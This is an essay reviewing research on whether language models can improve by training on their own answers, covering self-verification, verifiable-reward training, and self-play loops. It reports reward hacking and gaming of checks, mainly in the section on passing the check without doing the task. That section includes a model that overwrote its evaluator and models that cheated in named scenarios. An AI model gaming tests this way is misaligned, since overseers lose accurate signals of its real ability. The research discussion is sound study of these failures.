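Stronger models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they pick the same wrong option more often if both are accurate overall, come from the same developer, or share an architecture. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different kind of automatic judge and found that they tended to make the same errors, even when the researchers switched to the developers'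 more capable models. Some of these may not be real errors, since the human graders who set the standard disagreed with one another.

Writing tests doesn't necessarily make a model's judgment independent either. As Kim warned, the tests may contain the same misunderstanding of the task as the program. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes agents that repeatedly revised a program and wrote their own tests for it. Their results on these tests stayed well above their results on a hidden evaluation, and the usual restrictions on self-written tests didn't reliably close the gap.

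### Training the judge

If a model's ability to check answers doesn't automatically keep up with its ability to solve problems, researchers can train it to check. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, compared two ways of training on the same math problems. They trained three Qwen2.5 models with GRPO to give right answers, then trained fresh copies only to judge whether their own answers were right, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers in each batch.

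Training the smallest model to answer barely improved its judgment of another model's solutions, with accuracy rising from 45.6% to 46.0%. Training it to judge raised accuracy to 62.3%. The 3-billion-parameter model became a worse judge after learning to answer, dropping from 59.8% to 55.2%. However, the 7-billion-parameter model improved from 64.5% to 68.8%, close to the 69.5% reached by the copy trained only to judge. The claim that learning to answer doesn't improve judgment therefore holds for the two smaller models but not clearly for the largest.

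The effect in the other direction was more consistent. Models trained only to judge answers became about as good at producing them as models trained to answer. From the smallest model to the largest, the judging-trained models averaged 21.7%, 29.5% and 38.4% on six math tests, and the answer-trained models averaged 20.2%, 28.5% and 38.9%. The largest judging-trained model used about a quarter as many tokens as its answer-trained counterpart. The researchers also gave 7-billion-parameter models solutions with planted mistakes and asked them to continue. The judging-trained model recovered much more often, which suggests that it had learned to notice when its reasoning was going wrong.

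For all three models, alternating between the two kinds of training worked better than training only to answer, raising the average scores to 22.7%, 29.4% and 40.3%. This is the most promising of these results for a self-improving loop, because practice at judging can make the solver better, and the solver's new mistakes give the judge new examples to learn from. The loop could therefore keep reopening the gap between checking and answering.

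These experiments were small, however, and covered only math. The model got better at judging solutions because it was rewarded for agreeing with an automatic check against answers the researchers already had, so this wasn't a closed loop.

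## What training against automatic checks has achieved

The best-documented gains from training models on their own answers come from using an automatic outside check to supply the reward. A program compares the model's final answer with an answer key, runs its code against tests, or checks its proof step by step. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It shows how much a model can improve when its answers are graded accurately, though not whether the model can grade itself. If the gains ran out early even with near-perfect grades, a model that learned to grade itself perfectly wouldn't improve much either.

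### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek popularized verifiable-reward training in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* describes an experimental model, R1-Zero, that DeepSeek trained from a base model using only reinforcement learning, without worked human solutions. DeepSeek instructed the model to write out its reasoning and then its answer. A program separately rewarded correct answers and following this format, but not the content of the reasoning.

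On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition in which every answer is a number, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%. Both of these later scores are far above the average human contestant's (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, *Nature* version).

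The run lasted 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question, so the model learned from about 5.3 million of its own attempts. Its answers grew steadily longer. The model began to recheck its work and try other approaches, and at one point it suddenly started using the word "wait" much more often. After 8,200 steps, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer, and accuracy jumped. The checker hadn't changed, so the model's progress depended on more than reliable grading.

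Only the reinforcement learning was done without human solutions. The base model's training data already contained a great deal of mathematics and code, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's researchers say this data enabled the model to produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. They did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because evaluating each attempt took too long, and the finished R1 model improved little on its predecessor in that area. This fits Wei's claim that a check has to be fast to be useful for training.

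### AlphaProof

Training doesn't need an answer key if a program can check proofs. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepMind trained AlphaProof this way. The checker is part of Lean, a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can verify every step.

AlphaProof builds a proof by issuing short commands, such as one that splits a goal into two simpler goals. Lean either rejects a command or carries it out and returns what remains to be proved. As in AlphaZero, a neural network guides the search, here through possible commands. Each command subtracts one point from the program's score, so training favors short proofs.

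AlphaProof needed many different problems to learn mathematics, so a language model translated about 1 million problems into some 80 million Lean statements, with many versions of each. Many of the translations were wrong. In a test on 50 olympiad problems, the translator got 60% right on its first attempt. These mistakes didn't corrupt the rewards, because a mistranslated problem is still a statement that is either true or false. AlphaProof chose at random whether to try to prove or disprove each statement, and Lean could confirm either result. The software that assigned problems favored those that AlphaProof had sometimes solved and sometimes failed to solve.

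AlphaProof continues training while it tries to solve the hardest problems. A language model writes hundreds of thousands of variants of each problem, including simpler cases, generalizations and possible lemmas. AlphaProof trains on the variants and the original until it finds a proof. The table gives its scores on past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and the Putnam competition for undergraduates. A chip-day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day.

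| Method and average computation per problem | IMO problems proved | Putnam problems proved |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 chip-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 chip-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 chip-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 chip-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof proved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five human contestants solved. Another DeepMind program solved the geometry problem, for a combined score of 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into Lean, and each of AlphaProof's three proofs took two to three days.

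These results are the closest equivalent to AlphaZero in mathematics, but they took a lot of computation. Increasing the computation 1,000-fold, from 12 chip-hours to 500 chip-days, adds about 15 percentage points on each test. Translating the problems took about 100,000 chip-days, more than the roughly 80,000 used for the main training run. Hubert and colleagues note that competition problems use a fixed set of concepts, whereas research mathematics requires new ones.

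### DeepSeekMath-V2

Mathematicians usually write proofs in ordinary language, which no program can check with certainty. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found that models trained only to reach correct final answers still wrote invalid proofs and often accepted bad ones. They therefore trained a model to grade proofs and used its grades to train a solver.

They started with 17,503 competition problems. Experts marked a sample of model-written proofs with 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor gaps, and 0 for a fatal flaw. The grader learned to list a proof's errors and then give a mark. Its reward was

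1 − |its mark − the expert's mark|

so giving 0.5 to a worthless proof earned half the reward. This left a loophole, because the grader could give a flawed proof the right mark while inventing the errors it listed. The researchers trained a reviewer, again on expert judgments, to decide whether the listed errors were real and justified the mark. Including the reviewer's score in the grader's reward raised the average quality of the grader's reports from 0.85 to 0.96, as measured by the reviewer, without making the marks less accurate.

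The solver also had to grade its own proof. Before this training, it tended to declare its proofs correct even when the grader could easily find a flaw. In training, 76% of the maximum reward depended on the proof and 24% on the self-assessment. If the proof was worthless, the solver got nothing for calling it perfect but up to 24% of the maximum reward for accurately describing its flaws. The solver could earn the most by finding and fixing as many errors as possible before finishing.

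As the solver improved, its mistakes became harder to detect, as Zhou and colleagues also found for other models. The researchers therefore used more computation for grading. The grader read each new proof many times. Whenever the grader reported an error, the reviewer checked the report several times and took a majority vote. If enough confirmed reports agreed on the lowest mark, the proof received that mark. If no reading found a confirmed error, the proof received a 1. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. The marked proofs became new training data for the grader, so harder proofs produced a better grader, which in turn trained a better solver.

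The method assumes that confirming an alleged error is easier than finding one, as a reader argued in the LessWrong debate about verification. In the last two rounds, it replaced human marking entirely, and its marks agreed well with expert opinion in spot checks.

The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. Human experts marked these proofs. For each problem, the model worked on at least 64 candidate proofs, checked each one 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds.

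DeepSeekMath-V2 comes close to the loop that advocates of self-grading describe, in which a grader and a solver improve together, eventually without new human marks. But the original grading standard came from experts, and the problems came from competitions. Also, if the grader misses a mistake on every reading, the flawed proof gets full marks and enters the training data as correct. Two automated rounds are too few to show whether such mistakes build up.

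### Computer-checked proofs in 2026

By late 2026, models had moved from competition problems to famous unsolved ones. On September 8, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven with a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force.

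The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, but OpenAI denies having seen it. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that the same thing can happen with no outside force. Terence Tao reported in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (November 2026) that the proof also has a computer-checkable version.

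On October 6, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a version in Lean. The result implies that, for many optimization problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate solutions is as hard as the hardest problems in NP. In Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, says the proof uses a completely new construction.

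These proofs show that a model can do more than rearrange what people have already worked out, but they are less informative about training. A checker can confirm a finished proof or identify failed attempts for agents to repair during the search, but neither use changes the model's weights. AlphaProof also used Lean's results to train its network, and DeepMind published the details. A Lean proof of the Unique Games Conjecture establishes that the conjecture is true, but not whether the model that found the proof was trained with Lean. DeepSeekMath-V2 learned to write olympiad proofs without any formal checker.

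A checker also makes rare successes usable. If 10,000 independent attempts each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a proof, there is a 63% chance that at least one will succeed, and the checker can pick it out. Such a success might come from making enough attempts with a model that could already produce the answer occasionally, rather than from a new ability.

### Whether training adds ability

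The same doubt applies to the gains of trained models such as R1-Zero. Training may teach a model to solve new problems, or it may only make the model more likely to give solutions it could already produce. Researchers try to distinguish the two with pass@k. If a model has probability p of solving a problem, its chance of solving it at least once in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a model solves problem A 20% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. After training, it solves A 90% of the time and never solves B. Its average first-try score rises from 11% to 45%. But given 256 tries at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model could solve only A.

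*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models did better on the first try, but the original models overtook them as the number of tries rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, an original 32-billion-parameter model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 tries. In a training run done for the paper, accuracy on the first try rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 tries steadily fell.

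With so many tries, a model can reach the right number by luck, so the researchers read the untrained model's solutions to the hardest grade-school problems it had solved. For 24 out of 25 problems, at least one solution was valid. The pattern also held for coding, where guessing a program that passes every test is nearly impossible.

Yue and colleagues conclude that current training doesn't create new ways of reasoning and that the base model limits what the trained model can solve. If so, training against an outside check would sharpen the model as Huang and colleagues describe, but with a better way to choose which answers to favor. A loop built on such training would soon stall, because each round would start with fewer solvable problems than the last. A small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written solutions did solve more problems than its base model, however many tries each was allowed.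 But that improvement came from a stronger teacher, which a frontier model doesn't have.

Whether an ability counts as new depends on how many tries the model gets. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that, with enough tries, even random typing would produce a correct solution. They allowed up to 1,024, which they considered realistic. A model that solves a problem once in 100,000 tries would have about a 1% chance of solving it in 1,024. If training raised its success rate to one in ten, the model would in practice have gained a new ability, and it could learn from that problem in the next round of training.

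Yue and colleagues also left open whether much longer training would change the result. AlphaProof is some evidence that it can. With 300 steps of search, the fully trained program proved about 30% of past IMO problems, and versions from earlier in training couldn't reach that level even with vastly more search. Yue and colleagues found the opposite pattern. But AlphaProof had far more problems to learn from, and its guided search found solutions it would rarely have sampled, so its results don't show that longer training alone would be enough for an ordinary language model.

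### Combining skills

Another reply is that new abilities often combine old ones. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that a model that already has two skills can learn through reinforcement learning to apply one to the result of the other. They recommend teaching basic skills first, then using reinforcement learning to build advanced ones.

*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* tests reinforcement learning in an artificial language of symbols and rewriting rules, where the researchers knew everything the model had seen before and could inspect each step it took. The model was rewarded only for correct final answers, and it learned to solve new problems that the original model rarely solved even with many more attempts. Filtering the model's solutions and retraining it on the correct ones, as in STaR, helped early on, but the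 gains then leveled off.

*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studies a model trained with reinforcement learning on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Each solution is a tree of smaller calculations. After training, the model could solve problems with more numbers than it had practiced with, and problems whose trees had shapes it had never seen. But it learned shallow, balanced trees first and kept struggling with some lopsided ones.

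Results are worse when the training problems use only one skill at a time. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained separately on two mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each, but in almost all cases failed problems that required both. Accuracy on problems that required a new strategy stayed near zero in most settings. Training on combined problems seems to help much more. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of existing problems so that the answer to one became part of the other. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 69%, and one trained on the original problems scored 40%. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the scores were 78% and 58%. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, but that training on those skills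 alone may not be enough for a model to combine them.

Researchers disagree about whether a model can learn to combine skills without seeing examples of them combined. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models that had seen worked solutions to two-part problems learned through reinforcement learning to solve problems with three to five parts. Models that had the individual skills but had seen no such examples didn't improve at all, which conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' result.

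Training against an automatic check can therefore teach a model to do things it could not practically do before, at least when the tasks require new combinations of skills. This supports the case for self-sustaining improvement, since the model could use each combination to learn the next. Continued improvement would also depend on a supply of tasks that require combinations slightly beyond the model's current ability.

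### Gains from random rewards

Many reports of improvement became harder to interpret after *Spurious Rewards* (2025), in which Rulin Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO but assigned the rewards at random. The model's score on MATH-500, a standard set of competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when the rewards were correct. Because random rewards produced almost as large a gain, the model can't be learning much mathematics from the correct ones.

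The researchers trace the effect to a limit in GRPO, which stops rewarding a change once it has moved a token's probability too far in one update. Suppose the limit is 20%. A token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach the upper limit of 1.08, but it can fall to the lower limit of 0.72. The limit can therefore restrict only decreases in a common token's probability. Random rewards push probabilities up and down equally, and the limit turns this into a slight drift toward whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen's existing tendencies happened to help with mathematics.

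*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers a different explanation, that Qwen had already seen many of the MATH-500 problems. In its test on newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards produced steady improvement, random rewards produced small and unstable gains at best, and reversed rewards made performance collapse. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes that memorized problems explain the whole effect, because its researchers also saw it with training data they believe Qwen had not encountered. They argue that random rewards can make a model more confident in its most likely answers, which helps if those answers are good.

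All three explanations imply that the model already had the ability or the answers. *Spurious Rewards* also reports that random rewards often did nothing for other model families, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2. Much of the research on self-grading uses Qwen models, so a gain on a familiar mathematics test is weak evidence that a new reward works unless researchers also try a random reward, a fresh test or another model.

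### Passing the check without doing the task

Most automatic checks are only proxies for the real goal. An answer key doesn't check the reasoning, and tests cover only some of what a program should do. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of errors in such checks and concluded that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs.

Random errors mostly slow learning down. If a checker accepts a share a of right answers and a share b of wrong ones, the strength of the training signal is proportional to

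a − b

When a checker reverses 40% of its verdicts, it accepts 60% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, so a fifth of the training signal remains. In one experiment with this error rate, a Qwen model still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% for a model trained on error-free verdicts. At 50%, the checker accepts correct and wrong answers equally often, so no signal remains, and the model learned nothing. Some models tolerate fewer errors, and a Llama model collapsed when 30% of the verdicts were wrong.

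Errors that a model can learn to trigger are much more dangerous. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers made a checker for arithmetic problems accept wrong answers that contained the word "python". Accuracy after training was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when the checker was sound. When a similar loophole worked only half the time, the model didn't exploit it. Training can reinforce the use of a loophole only after the model happens to use it, so testing the checker on ordinary answers may not reveal a loophole that will later ruin a training run.

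Models also find loopholes that nobody planted. One logic benchmark required a general rule that explained a set of examples, but its checker tested only whether the resulting labels were correct. Trained models listed the labels one by one instead of finding a rule, and one model did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks. In a coding experiment, a model could overwrite the program that evaluated it. It eventually did so in 99.9% of its attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems.

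Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement expresses what the mathematician meant. An audit of five collections of formal problems found thousands of apparent defects, including statements that were trivially true or impossible to prove. Someone therefore has to compare the formal version of a famous conjecture with the original, although this is much less work than checking the proof.

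In SWE-bench Verified, a widely trusted benchmark, models try to fix real bugs in open-source software, and tests determine whether they succeeded. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that the benchmark had lost its value, as Epoch AI recounts in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Models had seen some of the problems during training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. The tests can also accept wrong ones. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, an automated attacker found a patch that was known to be wrong but passed the tests for 28.5% of the sampled tasks. A rising score on such a benchmark can reflect better programming, memory of the answers, or skill at passing the tests without fixing the bugs.

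Current models differ widely in how often they take such shortcuts. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published results from 25 scenarios in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The rate was 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. Evidently, a capable agent need not cheat often. But the scenarios test finished models, which may have cheated more or less often during training.

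Even a low rate of cheating could matter in training. If a model cheats on 0.8% of its attempts, a group of 16 attempts will contain at least one cheat about 12% of the time. On a problem that the model can't solve honestly, that cheat may be the only attempt that passes. If so, GRPO's simplest rule gives it an advantage of +0.94 and each of the 15 honest failures an advantage of −0.06. Training therefore reinforces cheating most strongly on the hardest problems, where an improving model has the most to learn.

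## Whether models that write their own problems keep improving

Training against an automatic check gradually uses up the available problems. People wrote most of the questions that DeepSeek-R1 and similar models trained on, and hard questions are slow to write. A model that wrote its own would never run out. Researchers have built several loops in which a model proposes and solves tasks while a program decides which answers are right. These loops show whether a model can keep finding useful practice when it doesn't have to grade its own answers.

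### Keeping pace with the solver

GRPO learns from a problem only if some attempts succeed and others fail. If the model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that n attempts will include both a success and a failure is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

Four attempts at a problem have an 88% chance of including both a success and a failure if the model solves it half the time, but only a 19% chance if the model solves it one time in 20. As the model improves, a given problem goes from too hard to useful to too easy, so the proposer has to keep raising the difficulty.

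Many problems written by models are too hard or too easy to be useful for training. In *SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a coding model made four attempts to repair each of 63 bugs that a model had planted in real software. Every attempt failed on 47 of the bugs and every attempt succeeded on 3, so 79% of the tasks provided no signal for GRPO. A stronger model repaired 17 of the 47 bugs at least once in four attempts, so not all of them were impossible to fix.

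### Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a model entirely on programming puzzles it wrote itself. The model writes a short Python program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. The puzzles are of the three kinds described earlier. If the program doubles a number and adds 3, the solver may have to predict that the input 4 gives 11 (deduction), find an input that gives 11 (abduction), or write the program (induction), which Python then tests on examples the solver hasn't seen. Python also runs each proposed program twice and rejects it if the results differ, because a puzzle with random output has no single right answer. The only example the researchers supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged.

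If s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward for a task is

0 if s is 0 or 1, and 1 − s otherwise

When the reward for writing a task is the fraction of the solver's attempts that fail, or zero if they all fail, tasks that the solver almost never manages earn little on average, because with only a few attempts they usually look impossible. If the true success rate is p and the solver makes n attempts, the average reward is (1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ. With eight attempts, that is highest when the solver succeeds about 26% of the time.

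The table shows average scores on standard coding and math tests before and after training.

| Starting model | Coding | Math |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion parameters | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 |

The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 50.4 overall, 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on human-written problems. Larger Qwen models gained more, and most of the gain was in math, although the puzzles were all about code. However, the Llama model gained much less, and the Qwen models' math scores also rose when Rulin Shao and colleagues rewarded them at random.

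Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, compared the trained 3- and 7-billion-parameter models with the originals. As Yue and colleagues found for ordinary reinforcement learning, the trained models did better with a few tries per problem and the originals did better with many. Here the originals' lead wasn't statistically significant, so self-play may preserve more of a model's range. The proposed problems got harder during training, but changing the reward to favor problems that the solver gets right half the time, where GRPO's signal is strongest, lowered accuracy by 2%.

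Training the proposer seems to have added little. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, the overall score of a 7-billion-parameter model fell from 46.8 to 45.4. In a similar comparison in *CompassPlay* (2026), rewarding difficulty raised coding scores by 1.9 points and left math scores about the same. *CompassPlay* argues that equally difficult tasks can differ greatly in what they teach, so it rewards tasks that would push the solver's weights in roughly the same direction as training on 32 math problems with known solutions. This improved on Absolute Zero's reward by 1.5 points in coding and 2.7 in math, but the 32 problems added outside information about what was worth learning.

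A proposer may also make tasks that only look harder. Zhao and colleagues tried requiring new programs to build on earlier ones, so that complexity would accumulate. The model often wrote a new program that just returned the earlier program's result. The task was valid but no harder than before, and they dropped the idea.

### Planting and repairing bugs

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* that self-play needs contact with real material. In their thought experiment, someone who could interact only with Python might learn every detail of the language, but not how people build large programs with it. The team, mostly at Meta, gave a 32-billion-parameter model copies of real software projects.

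As proposer, the model works out how to run a project's tests, plants a bug, and deletes or weakens the tests that would reveal it. Software then confirms that the original tests passed before the change and that some fail after it. It also restores the changed files one at a time to check that each contributes to the bug. As solver, the same model is given the damaged project and the missing tests. Its reward is +1 if its repair passes every test and −1 otherwise. Failed repairs become new tasks, since they resemble the mistakes that programmers make while editing.

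Training raised the model's success rate by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and by 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of real software problems. Throughout training, the model outperformed a copy trained on the same projects with human-written bug reports and tests. The skill carried over to a different format, since both benchmarks describe bugs in ordinary language and the self-play tasks never did.

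When the researchers simply asked the proposer for a bug, it made one-line changes, such as turning a 0 into a 1. The solver learned more when they told the proposer to remove large pieces of code or undo past changes. Rewarding the proposer for difficulty was barely better than rewarding it for any valid bug. Wei and colleagues suspect that a success rate estimated from a few attempts is too noisy to teach a proposer what makes a good problem. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) similarly cites research in which the rule for admitting tasks to training mattered more for stability than the reward did. A solver trained only on bugs saved from earlier self-play did worse than one that kept receiving new bugs.

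Wei and colleagues also explain why this kind of self-play differs from chess. In chess, one side's gain is the other's loss, so a player can keep winning only by playing better. A proposer gets its highest reward when the solver succeeds at the ideal rate, whether or not the solver learns anything. It could write a test that passes at random a quarter of the time. If the researchers fixed the tests, it could hide a random failure in the program and scramble the rest of the code so that no solver could find the failure. It could also set longer and longer multiplications, which would always be hard enough but teach the solver nothing except multiplication.

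A sufficiently capable proposer could therefore stop learning altogether. Wei and colleagues recommend basing tasks on large, varied collections of real code and ending the proposer's training before it learns such strategies. The strategies are theoretical, but the advice is a problem for anyone who expects language models to improve the way AlphaZero did, which got stronger as both sides optimized their play.

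Results at a smaller scale were also modest. When Liang and colleagues ran their own version of the method on a different model, starting from 101 software issues, the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 27.7% to 29.1%. It reached 31.7% when a stronger model supplied correct repairs for bugs the solver never fixed, and the proposer earned rewards for tasks that exposed such gaps.

### Self-Guided Self-Play

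In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier loops level off because the proposer eventually learns to earn its reward with useless problems, so they have a model judge the problems as well. They started with a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model already trained to write Lean proofs and made three copies: a solver, a conjecturer that invents theorems, and a guide that rates them. The goal was to prove as many as possible of 3,323 target theorems, ranging from school to undergraduate mathematics.

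In each round, the conjecturer looks at every target that the solver hasn't yet proved and writes a simpler theorem that might help. The solver makes eight attempts at each target and each invented theorem, and Lean checks the proofs. The solver then trains on its correct proofs, leaving out theorems that it proved in more than half of its attempts. The conjecturer trains on the reward

R = R_solve × R_guide

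R_solve is 1 − s, where s is again the share of successful attempts. It drops to zero if the solver never succeeds or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% in that round. The guide's score is

R_guide = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

The guide scores a theorem's relevance to the target from 0 to 5, its complexity from 0 to 4, and its redundancy as 1 if it has unnecessary assumptions and 0 if it doesn't. A complexity of 3 or 4, which a convoluted conclusion would receive, makes the whole score zero, so the theorem earns no reward. Suppose the solver proves a theorem in two of eight attempts, and the guide gives it a relevance of 4, a complexity of 1 and a redundancy of 0. Its reward is 0.75 × 6, or 4.5, before the software rescales the rewards for that round.

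After 200 rounds, the small model had proved more of the targets than a 671-billion-parameter version from the same developer could prove in four tries each (its pass@4), but the small model was training on these theorems and had about 1,600 tries at each. Ordinary reinforcement learning is a better comparison because it started from the same model and trained only on the targets. It left 1,346 of them unproved after 4 million attempts. Self-play proved almost 10% of those within 8 million attempts. The longer run doesn't explain the whole difference, because self-play needed fewer than 80 rounds to pass the level at which the researchers estimate ordinary training would stop improving.

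The invented theorems seem to have served as intermediate steps toward the targets. As the solver got closer to proving a target, it trained on more of the theorems the conjecturer had written for that target.

### How the proposer degenerates

When Bailey and colleagues removed the guide, the conjecturer began to write theorems whose conclusions were long chains of alternatives joined by "or". Such theorems eventually made up over 80% of its output, compared with less than 10% of the targets, and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the targets' length. A theorem like this can be difficult without containing any useful mathematics. The conjecturer now produced more theorems of suitable difficulty, so the solver had more to train on, but the solver proved fewer targets.

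But the guide had little effect on the final result. The estimated ceiling was 67.1% of the targets with the guide and 65.5% without it, and the estimates are uncertain by about 1.1 points. Giving the conjecturer the unproved targets appears to have mattered more. Without the targets or the guide, self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning. Self-play did better when the conjecturer was given the targets but received no training, though the solver soon learned to prove the kinds of theorem this conjecturer could write.

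The solver can also make the loop fail. When it was trained with a method closely related to GRPO, its attempts became so similar that it proved a given theorem either every time or never. Almost no theorem then earned the conjecturer a reward, and the advantage of self-play disappeared. The researchers' simpler method kept the attempts more varied.

*CompassPlay* describes a different degeneration on the same 3,323 targets. Its conjecturer was given a theorem that the solver had already proved, and was rewarded more for a new theorem that would train the solver in a similar way. By round 75, 96% of the theorems eligible for a reward were near-copies of those it was given, many with only the names changed. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty suppressed the copying. This version proved as many targets as a reward based on difficulty, using 40% fewer GPU-hours, though the researchers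 ran each method only once.

In both cases Lean's verdicts were correct, and the weakness was in the reward for choosing problems. People also had to notice the degeneration and design a remedy. Bailey and colleagues ran a long trial, read the invented theorems, and wrote instructions telling the guide to penalize the flaws they found. They don't expect a fixed guide to be enough for the hardest problems, because what makes a problem helpful will change as the solver improves. They suggest training the guide to recognize theorems that soon lead to a proof of their target.

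People supplied other parts of the loop too. The targets came mainly from existing math problems that software had translated into Lean, and Lean checked the proofs. The guide produced usable ratings only 55% of the time until the researchers trained it on 2,048 correctly formatted examples from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. Nobody had to write new proofs for any of this, but these inputs determined what the system worked toward and what counted as a good step.

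### Building whole environments

*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extends self-play beyond short puzzles and theorems to complete interactive environments. A model acting as the proposer writes each environment as a Python program, including the rules, the scoring and a hint. The proposer's reward is the solver's score with the hint minus its score without it. The proposer therefore gets no reward for an impossible environment, where the hint doesn't help, or for an easy one, where the solver doesn't need it.

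At 30 billion parameters, SPADE beat the best method with fixed environments by an average of 5.3 points on eight tests of math, science, code and reasoning. It worked best when the proposer drew on documents from a large text collection and on a record of past environments. But the model also writes the code that scores its answers. Running that code gives a definite score, but the score can be wrong if the model misunderstands the task.

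*Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes OPT-Zero, a system that invents planning problems, such as how to schedule a factory. Its proposer writes a description in words, a mathematical version and code to solve it. Its solver gets only the description and has to reconstruct the rest, and standard optimization software checks whether its answer matches. Without any curated training data, the system roughly matched methods trained on 10,000 to 200,000 examples. The software can find the best solution to the equations, but it can't check whether the proposer's description matches them.

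### A higher ceiling

Of these experiments, Self-Guided Self-Play is the most direct test of whether gains last. Bailey and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of targets proved after C attempts:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)ᴮ)

R₀ is the share proved at the start, A is the ceiling, M is the number of attempts needed to get halfway between them, and B controls how steep the curve is. The ceiling for self-play was 67.1%, about 7 points higher than for ordinary reinforcement learning. About 1,100 of the 3,323 targets would therefore remain unproved however long the system ran. Some of those may be impossible to prove because of translation errors that the researchers' filters missed.

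Gains therefore lasted longer than in earlier loops but were still shrinking, unlike those of a self-sustaining process. However, this experiment could not have shown unlimited improvement, because the share of a fixed set of problems solved can't exceed 100% and the fitted formula assumes a ceiling. Chen and colleagues classify improvement against a fixed outside evaluator as bounded for this reason. A stronger test would keep adding harder targets and measure whether each set took less effort than it would have without the previous one. It would also use theorems the model had not trained on, since the main results count only targets used in training.

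Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, treat theorems as points in a network, with links between related ones. The conjecturer moves randomly along these links to find new theorems for the prover. Under their assumptions about what a trained prover can do, the number of proved theorems can grow exponentially if the network is well enough connected.

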